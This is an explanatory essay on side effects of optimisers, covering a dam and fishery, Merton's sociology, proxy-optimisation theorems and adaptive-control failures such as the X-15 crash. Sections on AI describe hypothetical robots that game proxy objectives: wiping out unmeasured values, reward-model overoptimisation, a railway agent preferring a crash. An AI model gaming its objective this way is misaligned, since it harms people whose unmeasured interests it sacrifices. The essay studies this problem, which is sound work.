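# Unanticipated consequences of powerful optimisers acting on complex systems they do not model

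## What counts as an unanticipated consequence, and what does it mean not to model something?

An unanticipated consequence is an outcome of a purposeful action that the actor did not foresee. Sociologists have used the term since the 1930s, mostly when writing about government policy. Engineers, ecologists and AI researchers encounter such outcomes too, but use other words for them. In many of the most damaging cases, somebody sets out to raise or lower one quantity, succeeds, and in the process breaks something else that people depended on.

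### A dam and a fishery

The operator of a hypothetical dam is paid for each unit of electricity and wants to generate as much as possible over the year. The power from a turbine is P = ηρgQH, where Q is the flow of water through it, H the height of the water above it, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and η the turbine's efficiency. The operator controls only Q and H. To maximise output, it keeps the reservoir high and avoids releasing more than the turbines can take, because water that goes over the spillway generates nothing. It therefore stores the wet-season flood and releases it evenly through the dry months, which raises output. Eighty kilometres downstream, the river used to cover a plain for six weeks a year, and fish spawned in the shallows. The plain now stays dry, and the fishery fails two years later, when the missing young would have grown large enough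 to catch.

The operator is an *optimiser*, meaning any person, organisation or machine that selects actions to raise or lower a chosen quantity. That quantity, here electricity, is the *objective*. The objective is usually also a *proxy*, meaning that it captures only part of something broader that people care about, such as the prosperity of the valley. An optimiser's *optimisation power* is how far it can move the world towards states that score high on its objective. A larger reservoir gives the same operator more optimisation power, which also enables it to eliminate a larger flood.

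The operator also works from a *model*, a representation of how actions lead to outcomes. In this model, rain fills the reservoir, the gates set the flow, and flow and height together determine the power. The model includes nothing downstream of the dam. People who draw diagrams of systems mark such an edge with a cloud, which stands for a source or sink they have decided to ignore for the moment. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, warns that clouds are prime sources of surprise. In the operator's diagram, the river flows from the dam into a cloud that contains the fishery. The chain from flood to plain to fish is an *unmodelled dependency*, a causal link that something valued depends on but that the model omits. The lost catch is a *side effect*, a change that an action causes but that is not part of its goal. If the operator had no inkling of it, it is also an unanticipated consequence.

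Mozambique has a real dam much like this one. The Zambezi used to flood its delta every year, and the floods shaped the wildlife and the way of life of nearly half a million people. According to *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Environmental Flows in Mozambique* (2018), the Cahora Bassa hydroelectric plant has eliminated those floods since 1974 by managing the river for optimal energy production. Isaacman, in *Cahora Bassa Dam*, traces the timing and size of the releases to South Africa's demand for power, and writes that over one million peasants downriver felt the economic and ecological damage. *Assessing Environmental Flow Requirements for the Zambezi Delta* estimates that restoring some of the flooding would reduce the plant's output by less than 3%. On Zambia's Kafue River, however, the effect of a dam's altered flows on the catch is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so people have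 to find out for each river whether its fishery depends on floods, and how much.

Part of the difficulty is that a river with people living off it is a *complex system*, one whose many parts interact with feedback, delay and thresholds. Feedback means that an effect acts back on its own cause. Fewer adult fish lay fewer eggs, so one bad year reduces later stocks. There is a delay because a fish takes two years to reach catching size, and the operator can ruin two more spawning seasons before anyone lands a smaller catch. To see the threshold, suppose the river overflows its banks at 3,000 cubic metres a second and the natural flood peaks at 4,000. The operator can cut the peak by almost a quarter and the fish still spawn, but the next cut, though no larger than the earlier ones, prevents spawning for the whole season. An operator who reduced the flood gradually, and took the absence of harm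 so far as evidence that the cuts were safe, would be wrong once the peak fell below 3,000.

Definitions of complexity vary. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, lists feedback, stocks and flows, time delays and nonlinearity as concepts people must master to understand complex systems. A threshold is an abrupt kind of nonlinearity. According to one reviewer, Ladyman and Wiesner's *What Is a Complex System?* treats feedback, large numbers of parts, self-organisation and robustness as necessary, but nonlinearity as neither necessary nor sufficient. That may suit philosophers who want to define complexity, but an explanation of why harm takes people by surprise should include delays and thresholds because they account for much of the surprise.

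### Merton's five sources

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the subject in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. By purposive action he meant conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. He was most interested in organised action, because organisations tend to state their purpose and procedure, which lets an observer compare what happened with what they intended. An optimiser with a written objective is an especially clear case. Merton also warned readers not to equate unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones. A flood-control dam, for example, may unexpectedly create a lake that people love.

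Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. The simplest is ignorance. For example, the operator may not know that fish spawn on the floodplain. Merton did not regard all ignorance as a fault, because finding out takes time and effort that people need for other things, and some outcomes depend on so many circumstances that no practical study could predict them. Error means reasoning badly from the knowledge one has, or carrying out a sound plan badly. Habit is a common cause of error, as when the operator reuses a release schedule that worked well on a mountain river with no floodplain.

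Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" is a different sort of failing. With a blackout looming, the operator wants the power so much that they never ask what else the schedule will do. Basic values can have the same effect without any self-interest. A ministry that regards electrification as a duty may see no need to weigh its results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and lived frugally because their faith required it, but this made them rich, and their wealth eroded the frugality. His remaining source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behaviour it describes. If the ministry announces that the catch will hold up, for example, the announcement may attract new boats that fish the river out.

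The five causes act at different stages. Ignorance and error leave gaps in the model. Interest and values act earlier, by determining which questions people ask. In a self-defeating prediction, the model omits the effect of the forecast itself, because the forecaster has not accounted for how the audience will react to it.

### Harm that somebody foresaw

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Meadows quotes, complained that "side-effects" means roughly "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". Those are different conditions, but social scientists have often conflated them. Merton's later work, for example, used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and "unintended consequences" became the standard phrase. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, examine an objection that de Zwart raised in 2015 to treating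 the two words as synonyms. Actors anticipate whatever they intend, but an outcome that nobody intends may be either unforeseen or foreseen and accepted, and the word "unintended" does not show which.

People can anticipate a consequence they do not intend. A doctor may prescribe a drug expecting it to make the patient feel sick, because the cure seems worth it. China's one-child policy is a more disturbing example. Susan Greenhalgh's history of the policy, *Just One Child* (2008), records that its makers anticipated a shortage of girls. They went ahead and kept the subject out of public debate. In 2010 the country recorded 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. Commentators often call this imbalance an unintended consequence, suggesting that it surprised the government.

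A harm that has been forecast may no longer count as unanticipated when it occurs. Many fish in Lake Turkana, in Kenya, breed in areas that the lake covers only seasonally, and *Social-ecological change in the Omo-Turkana basin* cites projections that dams and other development upstream will cut the productivity of the lake's fisheries by more than two-thirds. The projections may prove wrong, but a government that builds after reading them cannot later claim that such a loss was unanticipated. *Unintended by Design* criticises how people use the term "unintended consequences" as a convenient way to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology.

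Some consequences also fall between those an actor foresaw and those nobody could have foreseen. Suckling, Hoolohan and colleagues (2021), in *Unintended Consequences*, call a consequence knowable if the decision-makers could have known about it, or found out in time, even if that meant asking experts in another field. Their example of a knowable and avoidable harm is a Northern Irish subsidy for renewable heat. The scheme paid claimants a generous, untiered rate for each unit of heat they generated, and there were anecdotal reports of boilers running round the clock and heating unused buildings. The official investigation concluded that the designers should have spotted the problem. They class the harm from hydropower as knowable but unavoidable in cases where an upstream country stores water that a downstream country needs for irrigation at another time of year. "Unavoidable" overstates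 this, because the obstacle they cite is the difficulty of international negotiation.

### Three places where a dependency can be missing

Suppose the fish catch below the hypothetical dam has collapsed. The link between floods and fish may have been missing from the objective (nobody counted the fish), from the model (nobody predicted the loss) or from the monitoring (nobody could have seen it). Any of these can occur without the others.

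The fishery may be missing only from the operator's objective. The operator has a biologist's report that predicts the loss to within a few tonnes, and the fisheries office publishes the landings every month, but the contract pays only for electricity. The fishery collapses even though everyone can see it happening. Another study would add nothing, but a charge for lost catch would help, as would a licence condition that requires a flood release each year. Cahora Bassa seems to be largely in this position. Researchers have compared six schemes for releasing water to the delta, so the dependency is known, but *Assessing Environmental Flow Requirements for the Zambezi Delta* describes dam management that remains focused on maximising hydropower.

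To isolate a gap in the model, suppose the contract makes the operator pay for every tonne of lost catch, and the operator still has the monthly landings figures. Its biologist, however, believes that low water in the dry season is the only thing that hurts the fish. The operator therefore tries to protect them by evening out the river's flow even more than profit would suggest. A heavier fine would make matters worse, because the operator would put more effort into a mistaken plan. It would help more to learn how the river affects the fish, by asking the people who fish there, comparing the river with an undammed one, and releasing a trial flood to see what happens to the young fish.

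Suppose instead that the operator has the right contract, understands the biology, and opens the spillway on schedule every year. One year a gate sticks and passes less water than the control panel shows. The river stays within its banks, and there is no gauge on the plain and no count of the landings. The stuck gate causes the harm, but the lack of monitoring determines how many years it continues. A gauge, a count, and someone whose job is to read them would be a fairly cheap remedy, though that person would also need to understand what the readings mean. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without recognising the scratch as undesirable. A fisheries office can likewise record a falling catch for years and attribute it to overfishing.

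The gaps tend to occur together, because people rarely model or measure what they have no reason to take into account. Closing one gap can leave the others open, as when a fine for lost fish has little effect because nobody counts the fish.

AI researchers arrived at similar distinctions in the 2010s. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the term "negative side effects" for the harm that follows when a designer specifies a task and ignores the rest of the environment. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. They treated this as a fault in the objective that would persist even with perfect learning and infinite data, and distinguished it from accidents in which the objective is right but the data or the model is inadequate.

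Later usage is looser. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply the phrase to both kinds of fault. They give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians, and attribute the splash to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for soaking people being undesirable. In the terms used for the dam, the gap is in the model if the car's software does not represent water leaving a puddle. If the software predicts the splash accurately but gives it no weight against travel time, the gap is in the objective, and a better simulation of puddles will not make the car slow down.

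## Why does optimisation damage what the objective leaves out?

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas. The dam operator's best schedule, which eliminates the seasonal flood, is a small example of the same problem.

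An optimiser mostly disturbs the omitted variables when it tries to push its objective to a level that ordinary conduct would not reach. If a dam operator's contract pays for 100 gigawatt-hours a year and no more, and ordinary operation already delivers about that, the operator has little reason to alter the river's flooding. Uncertainty weakens the protection that such a modest target gives. If the operator loses (v − 100)² points for an output of v gigawatt-hours, its expected loss is the variance of v plus the square of the gap between the average output and 100. Once the average is 100, the operator can improve its score only by making output steadier than a natural river allows, perhaps by building a much larger reservoir or taking control of the water that farmers use upstream.

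### Trading away what nobody counts

Russell's claim depends on the variables competing with one another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) present a model in which they compete because resources are limited. A human cares about L *attributes* of the world. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and the human's utility U(s) rises whenever any of the numbers does. A cost function C(s) rises with them too, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are allowed, so no one can have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

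The human has to act through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and increases with each of those J attributes. The robot starts from the present state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two attributes, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. The feasible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither attribute is below zero, so each extra unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the unit before it. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32. But people find beauty hard to measure, so they tell the robot to maximise x alone. Once the robot has used up the budget, it can raise x only by lowering y:

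| y | Largest feasible x | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness, but the robot does it because its score counts happiness and not beauty. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a true utility of 6, and the robot has some budget to spare. If it spends that first, happiness rises to 3.58 with no loss of beauty, and people are better off. Someone who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy was working. The robot then starts trading beauty for happiness, and true utility falls to 4.25.

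Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 extends this to any number of attributes. If the robot settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If one omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without losing any proxy utility. The reduction would also lower the cost function, which rises with every attribute, so the robot could slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes and still be in a feasible state. The new state would score higher, so the earlier one could not have been final. This argument holds however much people value the omitted attribute, so the robot will make the trade even when the loss to them is ruinous.

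Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system lowers diversity and well-being by equal amounts and raises revenue and engagement quality by equal amounts, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The plot in their paper has the same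 shape, and they find that maximising any other two of the four attributes also eventually produces a net loss.

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart. The law is usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers have since measured the effect. As Neth notes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported similar curves in 2023 for reinforcement learning with a reward model, a simplified stand-in for human judgement.

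### When the loss is serious

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a mistake. In another of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot gives up all the x it can, but each unit of x it gives up allows another unit of y, which people value twice as much, so this also maximises true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which such trades must turn bad. For any level of utility u, take all the states that the available resources allow and whose utility is at least u, ignoring the lower bounds for now. The condition is that this set is *compact* for every u, meaning that it includes its own boundary and extends only a finite distance in any direction. If the condition holds, then for any proxy, any omitted attribute and any u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually drives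 true utility down to u or lower, provided the attribute's lower bound is low enough. If the condition fails, it is possible to construct a proxy and a path that escape this guarantee.

The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, because 2 to that power is already 20. If the total must stay above −10, for example, neither can fall below about −14.3, so the set has limits on every side. The condition fails in the example where the true utility is x + 2y, because x can fall without limit while y rises to compensate.

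The proof reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that one of the feasible states with a utility of at least u has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute is still above its lower bound in that state, the robot can reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise the attributes the proxy counts. The resulting score is higher than that of any state with a utility of u or more, so a robot that keeps increasing its score must end up in a state with a utility below u.

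Diminishing returns make the condition plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility people gain per unit of extra cost. They show that compactness follows if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that marginal costs stay above some positive number. Their recommender example does not quite fit the theorem, though. Because its cost depends on the square of each attribute, reducing an attribute frees budget only until the attribute reaches zero, and a negative amount would use budget again. The system would therefore stop at zero, leaving the total at about 14.1, however low the bound was.

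Neth first objects that the floor may limit the damage. A robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x also ends at (4.25, 0), which raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. It misses much better states on the way, but people still gain by using it. He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If no outcome can be worse than −100, every feasible state has a utility of at least −100, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, since removing something from a feasible state always leaves it feasible. Yet a lower limit on utility does not prevent the failure. Neth applies a function to x + y that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order. Compactness no longer holds, but the robot ends in the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) still prefer where they were.

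He proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. The robot drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound, so it cannot reach the best state when this condition holds. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that the starting state is better than every feasible state where that attribute is at its lower bound. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start. A start at (3, 3) meets this condition because its utility is 6, and the highest utility possible with the omitted attribute at its lower bound is 4.25. A start at (2, 2) does not meet it.

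Given Theorem 1, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is still useful because it turns a question about compact sets into one people could try to answer: would any amount of extra electricity make up for a river that never floods? The answer may differ between the Zambezi delta and the Kafue. People only need to rank the outcomes, not put a number on each.

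A proxy that fails may still be worth using, because finding out what people really value also takes resources. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is about 2.40 in the two-attribute example. If identifying and maximising true utility would use up more utility than that, people should keep the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* instead compares the state the proxy leads to with the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). None of these results shows how quickly a proxy fails, so one that must fail in the end could still do good for years.

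### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who can intervene at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Intervening at intervals achieves nothing against the worst conceivable robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a minute gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility is concave and cost is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

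Under these assumptions, the human should build the proxy from the J attributes that are currently most sensitive. As long as those are strictly more sensitive than the rest, Theorem 3 guarantees that near the current state any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the two-attribute example, sensitivity is proportional to 1/2ˣ for x and 1/2ʸ for y. At (2, 4), which uses the whole budget, x is four times as sensitive as y and so is the right proxy. As the robot trades y for x, true utility rises from 6 to 6.64, at which point the two attributes are equal and equally sensitive. The human must then stop the robot, because it would otherwise keep increasing x until it reached (4.25, 0). The guarantee therefore also requires the robot to move slowly enough that it cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between interventions.

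A stronger result follows if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant. The human then repeatedly builds the proxy from the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot trades one off against the other, and the process converges on the best feasible state.

Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure. To choose each proxy, the human has to know how sensitive every attribute is, which means measuring true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests a less ambitious rule: optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse overall, and look for a better one. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. He acknowledges that even this can be hard to tell, because effects may arrive late and have other causes. Both problems occur in the fishery below the dam.

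### One wrong value among many

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent, confirm that its values closely resemble human values, and then let it optimise the world. They define an optimiser as a rule that converts initial probabilities for every state of the world into new ones, given a target function g and a number k for optimising power. At k = 0 the probabilities do not change. As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its highest value. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each state x by exp(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to one.

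Their simplest example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans on three of the four settings, but it ranks the crash highest. If all four settings are equally likely at the start and the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a crash is 25% when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and over 99% when k is 50.

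Cross and colleagues call a proxy *catastrophic* if every optimiser, whatever the initial probabilities, drives expected human value to its minimum in the limit. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. If humans do not value all states equally and regard none as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states, so one wrong state is enough. The threshold is a quarter at the junction and below 0.1% with ten switches, which have 1,024 settings. If humans regard some states as perfect, the threshold is higher, because the agent has to be wrong about all of those as well.

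Even an objective that includes every attribute may weight them wrongly. In the two-attribute example, a robot that maximises 20x + y still ends up with no beauty. A robot that maximises 3x + y does much better, stopping near (3.91, 2.32), where true utility is 6.23 out of a possible 6.64. The *frontier* is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues show that when the attributes are bounded, any point on the frontier is the best state according to some proxy that includes every attribute. How much people could lose therefore depends on how bad the worst point on the frontier is.

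These theorems establish that bad proxies exist and would pass the researchers' check, but not that training would produce one. The railway agent causes a crash because its single error gives the worst state the highest value instead of the lowest. Under the arbitrary assumptions that the error is equally likely to affect each setting and that the wrong value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the agent would prefer a crash in one case out of forty. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how likely catastrophic proxies are, and that an estimate would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training could produce. They nevertheless favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

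In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat both the designer's true preferences and the environment as random, and measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about those preferences. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises for outcomes does catastrophically badly unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits. An agent that acts at random is safe. In their example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, a random agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could do little harm. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless and that the present is much better than a typical one. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome, but has too little information about which ones people want, will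 then probably choose a nearly worthless one. The argument is much weaker for a system that can reach only outcomes people would tolerate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the true target. A correlation between a proxy and the true target in past data is only limited evidence that the proxy is safe, because an optimiser may choose actions that the data do not cover. The paper recommends validating a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face and the interventions it will guide.

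### Shared budgets and unknown links

Theorem 1 requires only that the attributes draw on a common budget and that the proxy omits one of them. It holds even if the robot can predict exactly what will happen to the omitted attribute, as the dam operator could when it had the biologist's report.

Other failures do involve ignorance. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists four ways a single optimiser can go wrong, based on Manheim's earlier work with Scott Garrabrant. Noise may weaken the connection between the proxy and the goal, so an optimiser that selects the highest scores is partly selecting for error. The model may omit factors that matter little in ordinary conditions but dominate in the extreme ones that optimisation creates. It may also leave out an abrupt change, such as the point at which a river no longer overflows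 its banks. Or it may misrepresent what causes what, so that the optimiser's intervention breaks the relationship it relied on. Apart from noise, these are faults in the model, and they can do harm even when the objective includes everything that people value.

The harm from an unknown link may also be cheap to fix once somebody finds the link. Suppose a coating on the turbine blades poisons the fish and nobody knows it. The operator gains nothing from the poison, and once a biologist finds the link, the operator can switch to another coating at little cost. If it released the flood, it would still generate less electricity.

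## What happens when the objective is right but the model is incomplete?

Control engineering shows how an unknown link, like the one between the turbine coating and the fish, can affect a system before anyone finds it. Its objectives are rarely disputed, since everyone agrees that a thermostat should hold a room at 20 degrees and an autopilot should hold an aircraft level. Engineers can also calculate exactly when some simple controllers will fail.

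A feedback controller measures an output, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Its *gain* is how strongly it acts for a given difference. A heater that adds two kilowatts for each degree below the target has twice the gain of one that adds one kilowatt. The system is *stable* if a deviation dies away, and unstable if it grows. The *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, such as a boiler or an aeroplane.

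### A gain with no apparent limit

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) uses a plant, the system being controlled, that the designer believes has the *transfer function* 2/(s+1). A transfer function describes how the output y responds to the control input u, and this one means that dy/dt = −y + 2u. If the target is zero and the controller applies u = −ky, where k is the gain, then dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y, so any deviation shrinks, and it shrinks faster as k rises. A steady push from outside leaves a deviation only 1/(1 + 2k) as large as it would be without feedback. According to this model, every positive gain is stable, and a designer who wants small deviations should choose the largest gain the hardware allows.

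The real plant has a second factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which might represent a motor that takes a moment to respond. It passes slow signals almost unchanged, with a delay of about 0.13 seconds, so a designer who tested the plant with slow signals would hardly notice it. With this factor included, the behaviour of a deviation depends on the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

The deviation shrinks to zero if every solution has a negative real part. Under the Routh test, a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c with positive coefficients meets this condition exactly when ab is greater than c. Here ab is 31 × 259 = 8,029 and c is 229 + 458k, so the system becomes unstable when k passes about 17.

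| Gain k | Share of a steady push that remains | Time for a deviation to halve, in the model | Time to halve, in the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.06 s | 0.22 s |
| 10 | 5% | 0.03 s | 0.45 s |
| 16 | 3% | 0.02 s | 3.5 s |
| 18 | 3% in the model | 0.02 s | never: it doubles every 3.9 s |

A designer who raised the gain in steps and checked only the steady deviation would see an improvement each time until the plant began to shake. At the limit, it oscillates at √259 (about 16.1) radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second. The lags of the two factors then add up to half a cycle, so by the time a correction takes effect, the deviation has reversed and the correction makes it larger.

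### Controllers that raise their own gain

A cautious engineer could fix the gain at 1. An *adaptive* controller adjusts its gains as it runs, which is useful when the plant is poorly known or changes over time. The controller in the example applies u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where y is the plant's output and r is the target signal, so k_y = −1 corresponds to a feedback gain of 1. The designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the error e is the desired output minus the actual one. The controller changes k_y at a rate equal to y times e. If the plant really were 2/(s+1), the ideal values of k_y and k_r would be −1 and 1.5. The simulations start them at −0.65 and 1.14, which is also far from the limit.

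By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that controllers of this type were stable. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the proofs assumed the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, which determines how steeply the plant's response falls off at high frequencies. The relative degree is one for the model and three for the real plant.

They identify two routes to instability. One requires a target signal that oscillates at a particular frequency. When they added an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second to the target, the error contained the same oscillation, and the adaptation fed it back with growing strength. The system became unstable while the gains were still at values considered safe under a linear analysis. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability in their simulation.

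The other route requires only a persistent disturbance in the output, at any frequency. If the target is zero, the error is −y, so k_y changes at a rate of −y², which is never positive. Any deviation that the feedback fails to remove therefore keeps moving the gain in the same direction. If a constant disturbance d shifts the output, the remaining deviation is d/(1 + 2k), and the gain rises at a rate of d²/(1 + 2k)². With d = 3, it would climb from 0.65 to 17 in about 800 seconds. With d = 0.3, the climb would take about 22 hours, so filtering the disturbance only postpones the failure. In one of the simulations, the output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation while the gain drifted until the controller failed.

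Rohrs's conclusions became more measured. In *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) wrote that engineers could not use any of the algorithms he examined with confidence, because they would become unstable "with a high probability". The 1985 paper limits the warning to the algorithms as originally published, and raises the question of how the adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones.

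The Swedish control theorist Karl Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary printed alongside the paper. He argued that a constant target provides enough information to determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. In the example, any pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y makes the output settle exactly on a constant target. The pair (−1, 1.5) does so safely, but (−20, 20.5), which also satisfies the equation, would make the real plant unstable. Disturbances push the gains along this line, and the data provide no correction. Åström's remedy was to vary the target slowly and by enough to determine both gains, or to switch off adaptation when the signals are uninformative. He summed up such schemes as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accept that informative signals help, but warn that the controller may then tolerate only an extremely small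 modelling error.

### The X-15 crash

Researchers often cite the fatal accident of an X-15 when they explain why they began to worry about adaptive control. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Three were built, and the third, which was the one in the accident, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Control surfaces have far less effect in thin air, so the right gain changes during a flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky write in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 lowered its gains when it detected oscillation at frequencies where engineers expected instability, and otherwise raised them. It was therefore designed to operate close to the limit of stability. Pilots generally rated the third aircraft at least as highly as the other two, which had fixed gains.

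Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight of 15 November 1967 in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, had no reliable control during that time. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin, and came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

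They conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from the oscillating control surfaces destroyed the aircraft. They also blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the ground team for reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. The limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but according to NASA (2015), they did not know that the motor contained a high-voltage component. The motor had flown on the X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, and they assumed it would be safe at any altitude.

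The accident therefore began with an unmodelled dependency of the flight controls on a wingtip experiment. This differs from the failure Rohrs described, because the MH-96 set its gain by a different rule and no slow drift preceded the crash. The controller was one of several causes, but it was necessary to the way the aircraft broke up.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident without data from the flight recorder. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking manoeuvre before the drift or the recovery from the spin, so the fault they assumed is only a possible explanation. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre, and claimed that such a controller would have made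 all of the program's roughly 200 flights safe. The simulation cannot support that claim, because their design explicitly allows for a loss of control effectiveness, the fault they imposed, whereas the real fault also corrupted the pilot's instruments.

### Performance and the room for error

A controller with fixed gains can also be fragile, even if it is optimal for its model. A *linear-quadratic regulator* minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If it can measure every variable in the plant's state, it remains stable at any gain above half the intended value. Real sensors are noisy and miss some variables, so engineers add a filter that estimates the state. The combination, known as *LQG* control, is also optimal if the model is correct.

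Control engineers have known since 1978 that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margin. The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, in which the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. Let q be the penalty on deviations and σ the intensity of the random disturbances, and let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). An actuator 6% too strong is enough to destabilise it when q and σ are both 1, and an excess of about 0.01% is enough when both are 10,000. Increasing the penalty on deviations, which is meant to improve control, therefore leaves less room for error in this system. Engineers can recover some of the margin by designing the filter for more noise than they expect, but the filter is then less than optimal for the expected noise.

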